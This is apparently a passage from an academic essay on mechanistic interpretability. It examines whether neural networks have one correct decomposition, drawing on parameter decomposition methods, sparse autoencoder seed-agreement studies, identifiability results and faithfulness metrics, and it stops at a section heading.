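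Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, describe how this can happen. They decomposed GPT-2 using only two sentences, one stating that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Predicting the last word of each takes only a small part of the model, so training can use the unused components to build a new, smaller circuit that makes the same predictions. Studying that circuit would teach a researcher little about GPT-2. To prevent this, Christensen and Smith replaced only a random selection of layers at a time, so that the components had to work alongside the original layers. Premise 2 is therefore false as it stands, and the argument depends on the stricter conditions in premise 3.

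### Whether the function fixes the weights

If very different weights could produce the same function on the same architecture, the parts found in one set of weights might seem like an accident of training. Olah notes that the weights of a network "aren't canonical", since one can renumber neurons or rescale their weights without changing any output. These changes produce only trivial variants, but a monist wants to know whether other changes also preserve the function.

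*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) calls a setting of the weights identifiable if every other setting that gives the same function differs from it only by reordering and positive rescaling. The paper proves that identifiable settings exist for every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer. These settings include a non-empty *open set*, so any small enough change to the weights of a setting in this set gives another identifiable setting. It follows that the number of independent ways small changes to the weights can alter the function is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron has one scale factor that has no effect on the function.

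The small network that computes the distance between $a$ and $b$ is identifiable. Its function bends only along the line $a = b$. The only way for two hidden neurons to produce this bend, with the right slope on both sides, is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, apart from swapping the neurons or rescaling their weights.

The word "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures. Within an architecture, the identifiable parameter settings could be a small minority, and the theorem doesn't show that training leads to one of them. The theorem also covers only plain ReLU networks and compares their outputs on all possible numerical inputs, whereas a language model receives only text.

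Grillo and Montúfar also proved that some networks with no superfluous neurons still aren't identifiable. To see how this is possible, suppose the first hidden layer has activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, and compare two versions of the rest of the network.

$$k_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2), \quad k_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + 2h_2), \quad y_1 = k_1, \quad y_2 = k_2$$

$$k_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1), \quad k_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2), \quad y_1 = k_1 + k_2, \quad y_2 = k_1 + 2k_2$$

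Because $h_1$ and $h_2$ are never negative, the ReLUs in the second layer have no effect, and both versions output $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 + 2h_2$. Neither version would work with fewer neurons, since two outputs that vary independently need at least two neurons in the preceding layer. But no reordering or rescaling of neurons turns one version into the other.

None of this refutes monism, because the two versions are different networks and each could have its own correct decomposition. The positive result also gives monism little support. Researchers already have the weights, so they don't need to infer them from the function. The distance network's function does fix its weights, but its hidden layer can be divided either into two excesses or into a signed difference and a correction. Both divisions fit every activation, so the monist still has to show that the weights fix the parts.

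### Three methods for dividing the weights

Braun and colleagues look for mechanisms in the space of all possible weight settings, using a method called *attribution-based parameter decomposition*. Their example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may belong to many neurons in several layers, but together they form a single direction in this space. Removing that direction should leave the output unchanged on any input that doesn't need the fact.

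1. Start with a number of candidate components, each as large as the whole network, and train them to add up to its weights.
2. For each input, estimate how much each component affects the output. The estimate uses gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each weight changes, so it is only approximate for the removal of a whole component.
3. Run the network with just the highest-ranked components, and train them to reproduce the original output.
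4. Penalise active components whose matrices have high *rank*. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one pieces that add up to it.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network compresses five inputs into two numbers and is trained to recover all five, using the formula $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$. The matrix $W$ has two rows and five columns. Its rank is 2, so standard matrix factorizations would divide it into at most two parts. Braun and colleagues instead took the five columns to be the mechanisms, because usually only one input is active at a time and it uses only its own column. The method found five components that pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the columns but were about 11% shorter.

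Another network computes $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ separately for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so each neuron must contribute to several of these functions. The method found a component for each of the 100 functions. It did nearly as well when the 50 neurons were split across two layers, although more of the components mixed two functions.

The method is very sensitive to its settings, including the number of components it keeps for each input. It also depends on how the network is laid out. Rank is a property of each layer's matrices, so a computation spread across two layers can count as more complex than essentially the same computation in one. Braun and colleagues say they would prefer a method that ignores such differences, because they want components of the algorithm, not the architecture.

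*Rank-one pieces and random removal.* Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the whole-network components with rank-one pieces of individual matrices. There can be more pieces than the rank of the matrix, which leaves room for superposition. A small auxiliary network predicts each piece's *causal importance* $g$ on each input, from 0 for a piece that the network can do without to 1 for a piece that has to stay. Training then multiplies the piece by

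$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays whole. A piece with importance 0.4 keeps at least 40% of its strength, and one with importance 0 can end up anywhere between absent and whole. The altered network has to give the same output as the original, while a separate penalty pushes the importances down.

The stochastic method matched the five columns more closely than the earlier, attribution-based method, with almost no shortening, but the two disagreed about the network with 50 neurons. Both divided the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one per function. The attribution-based method also divided the matrix leading out of the neurons into about 100 parts, whereas the stochastic method found 50 pieces that are active together and so form one large component. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the earlier answer was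 wrong because of a badly chosen setting, though they report that they had considered both answers possible before the experiment. When they made the penalty on importance too strong, the stochastic method also split the outgoing matrix into roughly one piece per function.

The researchers had a good reason to reject that split, because it came with larger errors in the output. But they did not fully know this network's mechanisms in advance, and they revised their view of them after seeing what a better method produced. This network is therefore weaker evidence than the five-column network that the method recovers the truth.

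Bushnaq and colleagues used the 2026 method, *adversarial parameter decomposition*, on a four-layer language model. The method trains the components to meet four conditions.

- They are parameter-faithful, so they add up to the network's weights.
- They are minimal, so as few as possible matter on any one input.
- They are mechanistically faithful, which here means that every selection of components that includes the important ones is enough to produce the network's output.
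- They are simple, so each involves as little computational machinery as possible.

To guarantee the first condition, the method adds a remainder to each matrix, equal to whatever the rank-one pieces leave out. The remainder always has importance 0, so the network has to work with or without it. The third condition gives rise to the *masked-reconstruction loss*,

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} D\big(f(x_b \mid W),\; f(x_b \mid W'(m))\big),$$

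where $B$ is the number of inputs, $W$ stands for the original weights and $W'(m)$ for the weights after multiplying every piece by its own $m$, which can be anything from $g$ to 1. $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of predicted probabilities are. Ideally the loss would cover every permitted choice of multipliers, but there are far too many of them. Random choices may miss a rare combination that ruins the output, so the method also searches for bad combinations, by repeatedly adjusting the multipliers in whatever direction increases the loss. Training then changes the pieces and their importances to withstand what the search finds.

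The third condition is strict enough to count components as important even when their effects cancel. Suppose one component raises an output by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as important. The same rule applies when a weight of 5 is split into 100 and −95. Both parts matter on any input that uses the weight, whereas an undivided 5 needs only one component, which is better by the second condition.

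In the language model, the method used about 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces available for 24 matrices. On average, 205 mattered at any one position in a text. Many of the pieces have recognisable roles. In the second attention layer, for example, one responds to the word "it", and another to line breaks and the ends of texts. The decomposition holds up against short searches for damaging combinations but not against long ones.

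Some parameter-space methods drop the requirement that the components add up to the weights. One is *local loss landscape decomposition*, which Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey proposed in 2025 and which Christensen and Smith contrast with their own work. A loss landscape describes how a network's error, or some other measure of its output, changes as its weights change. The method collects a gradient for each input and looks for a small set of directions in parameter space that can rebuild all the gradients, using only a few for each gradient. It therefore describes how the outputs would respond if the weights moved slightly, while the other three methods describe what happens when part of the existing weights is missing. These two effects can be unrelated. In a network that computes $y = wx$, the slope of the output with respect to $w$ is $x$ whether $w$ is 5 or 50, so the slope gives no information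 about the size of the weight, which a decomposition has to account for.

### One made-up component for every input

Bushnaq and colleagues explain the need for the third condition with a deliberately bad decomposition. For every input, they invent a component that gives the right output on that input, and declare it important only there. They then add one more component so that all the components sum to the network's weights, and declare it unimportant everywhere. This decomposition is parameter-faithful and needs only one component per input, but it is worthless because it amounts to a lookup table that one could write without examining the network.

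A network with one weight, which computes $y = 5x$, shows how the third condition excludes such tables. Suppose its only possible inputs are 1 and 2. The table contains a component A for the input 1, a component B for the input 2, and a remainder C. A and B must both be 5 to give the right outputs, so C must be −5 for the three to sum to the network's weight. Only A is supposed to matter on the input 1.

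| Components left in place | Total weight | Output for input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 5 | 5 |

The table passes if the researcher removes all the unimportant components together or removes none. It fails if she removes only one, and the third condition requires it to pass in that case too. The same test excludes less extreme versions, such as dividing one general mechanism into many pieces that each handle a few inputs.

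The condition also lets researchers combine explanations of different inputs. If one set of components explains the output for one sentence and another set explains the output for a second sentence, the two sets together should still give both outputs. A and B fail this requirement because together they give 10 for the input 1. If the requirement held, a researcher could start by explaining single sentences and build up to an account of the whole model.

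There is some evidence that the condition works outside toy examples. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half to four times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The transcoders they trained for comparison used nearly all their entries, however many they had. The steady number suggests that the method doesn't split mechanisms just because more pieces are available, though it doesn't show that each run found the same pieces.

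Excluding lookup tables is a substantial achievement that no argument from activations alone matches. Premise 3 still needs two assumptions. The first is that the network doesn't use everything at once. Bushnaq and colleagues assume this, arguing that a network without parts that do different things on different inputs couldn't be decomposed anyway. That may be so, but then meeting the conditions can't by itself show that every network has mechanisms. The second assumption is that the fourth condition, simplicity, has a clear meaning. The whole network, taken as a single component, satisfies the first three conditions perfectly, because it uses one component per input and leaves nothing over to remove. Only the simplicity condition rules it out, and simplicity still has no general measure.

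### The same weights with different inputs

Premise 4 fails in a very small case, even if simplicity just means having rank one. Suppose a network copies two numbers to its output, and its only weight matrix is the identity matrix. We can write that matrix as a sum of two rank-one pieces in more than one way.

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{bmatrix}$$

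The first pair of pieces copies whatever lies along the horizontal and vertical axes, and the second copies whatever lies along the two diagonals. There are infinitely many other pairs, because any two perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$ satisfy $uu^{\top} + vv^{\top} = I$. All these pairs are parameter-faithful and consist of rank-one pieces, so the choice between them depends on the second condition, that as few pieces as possible should matter on each input.

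For the input (1,0), the horizontal piece outputs (1,0) and the vertical piece outputs (0,0), so only the horizontal piece is needed. The diagonal pieces output (½, ½) and (½, −½), so both are needed. For the input (1,1), only one diagonal piece is needed, but the horizontal and vertical pieces are both needed.

| Inputs | Pieces that matter, axis pair | Pieces that matter, diagonal pair |
|---|---|---|
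| Always on one of the two axes | 1 | 2 |
| Always on one of the two diagonals | 2 | 1 |
| Spread evenly in all directions | 2 on almost every input | 2 on almost every input |

If the inputs are always on an axis, and both axes occur, the axis pair is the only pair that needs just one piece per input. So the conditions can single out one answer, as a monist hopes. But this answer depends on the inputs, since the matrix is the same in all three rows. If a share $s$ of the inputs lies on the axes and the rest on the diagonals, the axis pair needs an average of $2 - s$ pieces per input and the diagonal pair needs $1 + s$. If $s$ falls from 51% to 49%, the diagonal pair becomes the better of the two, although no weight has changed.

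When the inputs are spread evenly, every pair of perpendicular directions does equally well. The monist can reasonably reply that if two pieces always matter together, the real component is their sum, which is the identity matrix whichever pair one started from. The choice of pair is then just a way of writing down one rank-two component. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey make the same point about the large outgoing matrix in the network with 50 neurons. Its pieces "need not align with any particular basis", because they are active together and add up to the same total.

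They also tested a version of the five-input network with an identity matrix inserted between its two steps. The method correctly split the identity matrix into two pieces that matter on nearly every input, rather than five pieces, one for each input. The pair it found has no special status. In an idealised version of this network, the five inputs point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so rotating everything by 72° only exchanges one input for another. No pair of pieces stays the same under this rotation, so rotating any pair gives a different one that does exactly as well. Grouping the two pieces into one component again removes the problem.

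Grouping doesn't remove the dependence on the inputs. The correct list for the copying network would be two axis components for one set of inputs, two diagonal components for another, and a single undivided component for a third. Grouping the components of either of the first two lists can't produce the other. Likewise, the five columns that all these methods are meant to recover count as separate mechanisms because usually only one input is active. If all five inputs were normally active at once, each case would need all five columns, but two rank-one pieces would be enough to make up the whole matrix.

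This weakens the contrast with activation-based methods. Chughtai and Bushnaq complained that a dictionary can reflect patterns in the inputs that the network doesn't use. In the copying network, if the inputs lie along the axes, a dictionary and a parameter decomposition would both return the axes, although the network treats every direction alike. The inputs do influence a dictionary more. In the rotating layer, they could give a dictionary fifty entries for fifty stretches of the curve. But a parameter decomposition would need to account for one rotation, and fifty narrow pieces would interfere with each other when pieces were removed at random.

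### Whether the data belong to the mechanism

A monist can accept that the inputs help select the parts but deny that this is a defect. Mechanists hold that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, and for a trained network that phenomenon is its handling of the kind of input it was trained on. Braun and colleagues build this into their second condition, which requires as few components as possible on the training data. Which data a network was trained on is also a fact about its history, so appealing to those data doesn't make the answer depend on a researcher's taste. If a network learned to copy pairs of numbers from examples in which at least one number was always zero, it seems fair to say that it copies two separate quantities.

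This reply gives the monist a more plausible thesis, that a network and its training data together have at most one correct decomposition. The thesis needs an account of which data count. Developers usually train a chatbot on general text and then on conversations, and people then use it for things neither stage covered. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest saving effort by decomposing a model on part of its data, which they expect to recover only the components relevant to that part. In the copying network, this could instead give components that are missing from the decomposition on the full data. If 60% of the inputs lie on the diagonals and 40% on the axes, the diagonal pair does better than the axis pair on the full data, but the axis pair is best for the inputs on the axes.

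The revised thesis is also incompatible with the idea that made monism attractive, that the file storing a network must contain the answer to any dispute about its parts. Suppose two developers train networks to copy their inputs, one with inputs on the axes and the other with inputs on the diagonals, and both end up with exactly the identity matrix. The files are identical, and the networks will respond identically to every input and intervention. On the revised thesis they have different mechanisms, and a researcher could tell which has which only by looking up what each was trained on.

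## Tests of whether repeated decompositions of one network agree

If a fixed network and its fixed training data together have exactly one correct decomposition, a method that finds it should return the same parts on every run. Researchers have tested this by decomposing the same network several times.

### Matching the parts of two runs

Training a decomposition starts from random numbers. Researchers can repeat it with a different random seed, which changes only those starting numbers, or with more or fewer parts available. The parts come out in an arbitrary order, so the next step is to find each part's closest counterpart in the other run. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

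$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, whatever their lengths. Some researchers average the similarity of each part to its nearest counterpart. Others pair the parts one to one, in whatever way gives the highest total.

A common rule counts two parts as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45°. In two dimensions, this rule would match a horizontal direction with a diagonal one. But in a layer with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

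Perfect agreement wouldn't prove that a decomposition is correct. A method that always lists the single neurons gives the same result every time. The sparse autoencoder that learned one entry for each kind of coloured shape, even though later layers read colour and shape separately, might also make the same mistake in every run, because the data and the penalty that led to it don't change.

Disagreement between runs is also ambiguous. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two dictionaries, one trained on a fraction of the other's data, converge to the same entries if both runs have the same objective, both have enough representative data, training reaches the minimum, and every minimum has the same entries apart from their order. If two runs disagree, at least one of these conditions has failed, but only a failure of the last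 suggests that there is no unique answer.

Decompositions of one network can disagree when one is trained on much less data than the other. Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries on Gemma 2, a Google language model, and compared them with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens (words or word fragments). A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, but only 2% of its entries matched entries in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

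### Dictionaries trained on the same activations

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two dictionaries trained on one layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Each had about 33,000 entries and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Every entry has one vector that detects it and another that it adds to the rebuilt activations. An entry counted as shared if both vectors had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same entry in the other dictionary. By this standard, 42% of the entries were shared. For dictionaries of 131,000 entries trained on the larger Llama 3 model, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical run appeared in no other run.

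Some of the unmatched entries had clear meanings, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Longer training increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training objective, which has many local optima, meaning solutions that no small adjustment improves even if a better one exists elsewhere. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. Their explanation doesn't rule out such a list, though. If the runs stopped at different local optima, there could still be a single best dictionary that most of them missed.

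Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, where they report an average similarity of about 0.80 on the same Pythia model. Their test was easier in some ways, because they compared only the vectors that rebuild the activations, used half as many entries, and chose the training settings that gave the most agreement. The average similarity was 0.96 for the most frequent group of entries and 0.51 for the rarest.

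They also show that runs can disagree even when there is a correct answer and each run finds it. They generated artificial activations from 80 known features and trained dictionaries with 160 entries. Each dictionary matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched the other dictionaries at only 0.77. The second score is lower because it depends on how well all 160 entries match, including the spare ones, and not just the 80 that correspond to true features.

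*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each entry recurs. About half of the entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in at most 5%. The entries that almost never recurred mattered less than the stable ones. Removing them barely affected the rebuilt activations or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable entries because they were active less often.

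The researchers then repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the stability disappeared. The method and the text alone therefore can't explain the agreement on the trained model. This supports the monist more than a high similarity score by itself, though a method could still misdescribe a trained network the same way every time.

### Parameter decompositions with different seeds

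Bushnaq and colleagues ran a similar test on their four-layer language model. They decomposed its weights with five random seeds, and also trained ordinary transcoders and cross-layer transcoders, whose entries can contribute to several later layers. The table shows the average similarity between a part and its nearest counterpart in another run. The columns separate methods that only have to preserve the network's final predictions from those that must reproduce each layer's output.

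| Parts compared | Trained on final predictions | Trained on each layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transcoder entries | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder entries | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Output vectors of weight pieces | 0.48 | – |
| Input vectors of weight pieces | 0.52 | – |
| Whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 | – |
| Pieces grouped into components | 0.32 | – |

Before any training, the similarity is about 0.13 for single vectors and 0.01 for whole pieces, so the runs agree far more than they would by chance. But an average of 0.28 means at most 40% of the pieces can have a counterpart with a similarity of 0.7 or more.

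Whole pieces score lower than single vectors partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarity of their input vectors and that of their output vectors. Here, 0.48 × 0.52 is about 0.25. It is therefore fairer to compare the transcoders' figures with those for single vectors.

The training objective also has a large effect on how well repeated decompositions agree. A layer's output has hundreds of numbers per token, and some of their variation may have no effect on the prediction. A method that must reproduce all of that variation has less freedom than one that only has to preserve the prediction. When parameter decomposition and transcoders are both trained on final predictions, repeated runs of parameter decomposition agree with each other slightly better than repeated runs of transcoders do.

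Olah's transcoder learned an unfaithful extra entry for a repeated input, and that entry would presumably appear in every run with the same data and penalty. So the 0.81 for ordinary transcoders is not evidence that they are more faithful.

### The same number of different parts

The runs agree much better on how many parts there are, because the number of pieces in use hardly changes when more are available. Larger transcoders do use more entries. To check whether they were splitting old entries rather than finding new ones, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for entries in a small transcoder that had more than one counterpart, with a similarity above 0.5, in a transcoder eight times as large. They found that 57% of entries did, compared with only 2.7% of pieces in the same test of parameter decomposition.

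The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a piece counts as split only if it has two counterparts with similarity above 0.5. Output vectors from runs that differ only in their seed have an average similarity of 0.48, so many pieces probably had no counterpart above 0.5 and couldn't count as split.

Repeated runs can agree on the number of pieces but disagree on the pieces themselves. In the network that copies two numbers, if the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, one run might return the two axes and another the two diagonals. Both runs find two pieces, but each vector has a similarity of only 0.71 to its nearest counterpart, and each whole piece has a similarity of only 0.5. Allowing more pieces wouldn't change the count, because two are enough.

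If this were the only reason for the disagreement, grouping the pieces should remove it, as it does in the copying network. But in the language model, grouping raised the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32, though a more carefully tuned method might raise it further.

### Degeneracy

Bushnaq and colleagues find the idea of one correct decomposition appealing but suspect that neural networks have more *degeneracy* than this idea allows for. Degeneracy is the existence of many parameter settings or internal arrangements that do equally well, and they think it is one reason networks learn so successfully, since a good solution is easier to find when there are many. They think it quite possible that even their own conditions leave "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all mechanistically faithful. They therefore regard agreement between seeds as desirable but less important than faithfulness.

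This argument is incomplete because the degeneracy that helps a network learn is a choice among different sets of weights, whereas the weights are fixed when someone decomposes a trained network. But there can also be more than one way to decompose a fixed set of weights. Suppose a network computes $y = 3x_1 + 2x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero on every input. Its weights are (3, 2), and each row of the table shows a way to split them into one piece that affects the output and another that never does.

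| Piece that matters | Piece that never matters | Similarity of the first piece to (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 |
| (3, 2) | none | 0.83 |
| (3, −7) | (0, 9) | 0.39 |

All three splits add up to the weights, need only one piece for each input, and still give the correct output without the other piece. Infinitely many other splits also do this, because the second number in the first piece can be anything.

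In each of these splits, removing the first part reduces the output to zero and removing the second changes nothing, on any input that occurs. The splits are therefore not real rivals when their parts are paired and compared by the effects of removing them. Comparing by cosine similarity would still class the first and third splits as different. A whole space of optimal components would refute monism only if some of its members differed in the effects of removing their parts, and low cosine similarity doesn't show that they do. A better test of monism would match parts by the effects of removing them.

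A language model's activations may leave few directions unused overall, but they leave many unused on a small set of inputs. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) describe a method for finding only the mechanisms behind chosen inputs, leaving the rest of the weights in one undivided remainder. They found that pieces trained on the chosen inputs alone took arbitrary values in directions those inputs didn't use, and that removing those pieces disrupted the network on other texts. To limit this arbitrariness, their method also trains on general text, where the remainder stays in place.

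They applied the method to the same four-layer model with just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with the standard abbreviations "np" and "pd". Two runs with different seeds agreed closely, especially on the input vectors. The runs agreed less on the output vectors in the attention layers' query and key matrices, whose outputs the network combines by taking dot products. Rotating both outputs in the same way leaves every dot product unchanged, so the output vectors of a pair of pieces can change together without affecting the result.

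The narrower task may be easier to optimise, which would support the monist's view. But the parts the runs agreed on were also coarser. The runs needed only 77 pieces for the two prompts, while at least 1,708 pieces of the full decomposition are active on those prompts. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that the method can merge pieces that always act together on the chosen inputs, even if they belong to different mechanisms on other inputs.

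### Redundant mechanisms that the method can miss

Decompositions can also disagree because of the condition that as few pieces as possible should matter on each input. If a network has two mechanisms and either is enough for the right answer, a decomposition can mark either one as important and treat the other as removable, and both choices do equally well. In the targeted method, the mechanism treated as removable becomes part of the remainder.

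Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this with a small transformer that copies a number from one position to another. During training they randomly switched off one of its two attention layers, so each layer had to learn the whole task. Their decomposition missed many of the pieces in these layers.

The researchers detected the missing pieces by removing each piece they had found, first from the full network and then from a reduced network made only of the active pieces. If the full network contains a backup that the decomposition overlooked, removing a piece does little harm to the full network but more to the reduced one. This pattern also appeared for some pieces in a decomposition of the language model's processing of CSS, a language for styling web pages. The researchers call the evidence preliminary because the test is informative for only a small fraction of pieces. The test found no sign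 of missing mechanisms in a larger model's handling of the numpy and pandas prompts.

A monist can reply, as with redundant circuits, that the correct decomposition lists both mechanisms. But here the reply undermines the parameter-space argument, whose third premise identifies a network's mechanisms with a few components that are enough to produce each output. In the copying network, a decomposition that leaves out a real mechanism meets this standard better than one that lists both.

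### What the monist can answer

Someone who believes a network has one correct decomposition can blame disagreement between runs on imperfect optimisation. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition doesn't fully meet its own conditions. When they searched for a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces, the error in its predictions was 0.83 on their measure after 20 steps and about 25 after 160 steps. Disagreement between two such runs therefore doesn't prove that two different decompositions can meet the conditions.

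Better optimisation improves learned dictionaries. A standard sparse autoencoder estimates in a single step which dictionary entries are active. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, instead solved for the active entries separately on every input and added a penalty on near-duplicate entries. Their method recovered the true features almost perfectly in 16 artificial settings, including some where older methods failed. Across those settings, methods that agreed more between seeds also recovered the true features more accurately, with a correlation of 0.90. On four real models, their method's average similarity between runs was 0.84, only 1.9% better than that of the best earlier method.

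If imperfect optimisation fully explains the disagreement between runs, agreement should keep rising as the objective improves, and runs that disagree should have missed the best solution. Two runs that reached the same minimum with different parts would be evidence against this explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues' results also seem to weigh against it, since the share of entries that almost never recur stopped falling at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens.

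A second possibility is that the methods lack a constraint that would single out the correct answer. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a result that favors the monist. Suppose every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed list whose directions are distinct enough, and the inputs include many varied examples of every combination of $K$ features. Then no other exact dictionary that meets the same distinctness condition can use fewer entries per input, and any smaller one needs at least $2K$ entries on some input, so the most efficient dictionary is unique.

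The theorem doesn't cover the coloured shapes example, because no object is both red and blue and so one of the combinations never occurs. Peng and colleagues also tested predictions from their theory on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the entries in 4,096-entry dictionaries had counterparts in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their entries. A fixed list of features would explain the matches, but it would also have to explain the entries that didn't match.

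A constraint can produce agreement without bringing the decomposition closer to the correct one. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, dictionaries trained with a penalty on the total strength of their entries had almost no unstable entries, but they captured 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for a standard dictionary with about as many active entries. When Choi and colleagues left out their penalty on near-duplicates for an image model, agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 entries were duplicates. To support the monist, a new constraint would need a justification other than the agreement it produces. It should also improve something that was not a training target, such as predictions of the effects of editing the network.

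Finally, the parts might differ individually but be equivalent as a set, like the axes and diagonals in the copying network. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of unstable entries from different runs mostly lie in the same region of activation space. They reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but an entry for one of the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

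If this reply is right, separate runs should agree on the right groups of parts even when they disagree on the members. Grouping brought only a small improvement in the language model, so the reply has little support so far. It also has a drawback, because the 20 features in the artificial example really were separate, and a decomposition that listed the plane as one part would be incomplete. In GPT-2, the shared region is far larger than a plane. The unstable entries spread over the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, so agreement between two runs on this region would determine almost nothing about the individual parts.

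## Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Even the most careful decomposition of a language model fails to meet its own conditions if someone searches long enough for a damaging combination of parts to remove. Such failures suggest another reply to the monist. Any description much shorter than the network leaves something out, so no short description is exactly faithful, and the sensible question is how faithful each one is. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) takes this view, following a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg that treats faithfulness as a continuum.

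If they are right, no short description is faithful, so the monist claim that at most one is faithful is trivially true. The monist needs a stronger claim, that one decomposition is more faithful than all its rivals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi already treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, defining it as the extent to which an explanation matches a single ideal one. But comparing faithfulness requires a measure, and researchers use several.

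### Turning a match into a score

Causal abstraction is normally all or nothing. Geiger and colleagues extend it to degrees by letting the researcher choose a function $\mathrm{Sim}$ that compares two states of the algorithm, a probability distribution $P$ over interventions, and a statistic $S$ that combines the comparisons into one number:

$$S_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)),\ \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big].$$

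The two states compared are the two sides of the exact condition. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the special case in which $\mathrm{Sim}$ is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is the average.

In one example from Geiger and colleagues, the low-level system adds whole numbers and the high-level model adds only the tens. For 17 and 25, the system gives 42, which rounds down to 40, while the model gives 10 + 20 = 30. The model is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45% of pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5. An earlier proposal, which they mention, uses the largest error instead of the average. To see the difference, we can compare this model with a rival that adds the tens and then adds 5.

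| | Average error | Largest error | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the tens | 4.5 | 10 | 55% |
| Add the tens, then add 5 | 5 | 5 | 0% |

The first model has a lower average error than the second but a higher maximum error. Geiger and colleagues accept that the correct measure depends on the situation. They say that, for safety reasons, someone might need an account that is perfectly faithful on some inputs and only roughly faithful on others.

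For circuits, the usual measure compares the circuit with the whole network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives it as

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m$ is some average measure of the output, such as the score of the correct answer. $M$ is the whole network, $C$ is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\emptyset$ is the network with everything ablated. If these give scores of 5, 4.2 and 1, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.2/4, or 0.8. A second measure, completeness, records how much of the performance survives when the researcher ablates the circuit itself. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

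The two measures can disagree. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a circuit of 20 neurons for each of 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. Fourteen of these circuits had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but ablating the circuit cut the probability of the right word at least fivefold for only 11 of them. So for some prompts the circuit was enough to produce the word, but the network could also produce it another way. The average faithfulness was 1.01, and a score above 1 means that the neurons outside the circuit, taken together, normally lower the answer's probability.

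### Scores that change with the ablation

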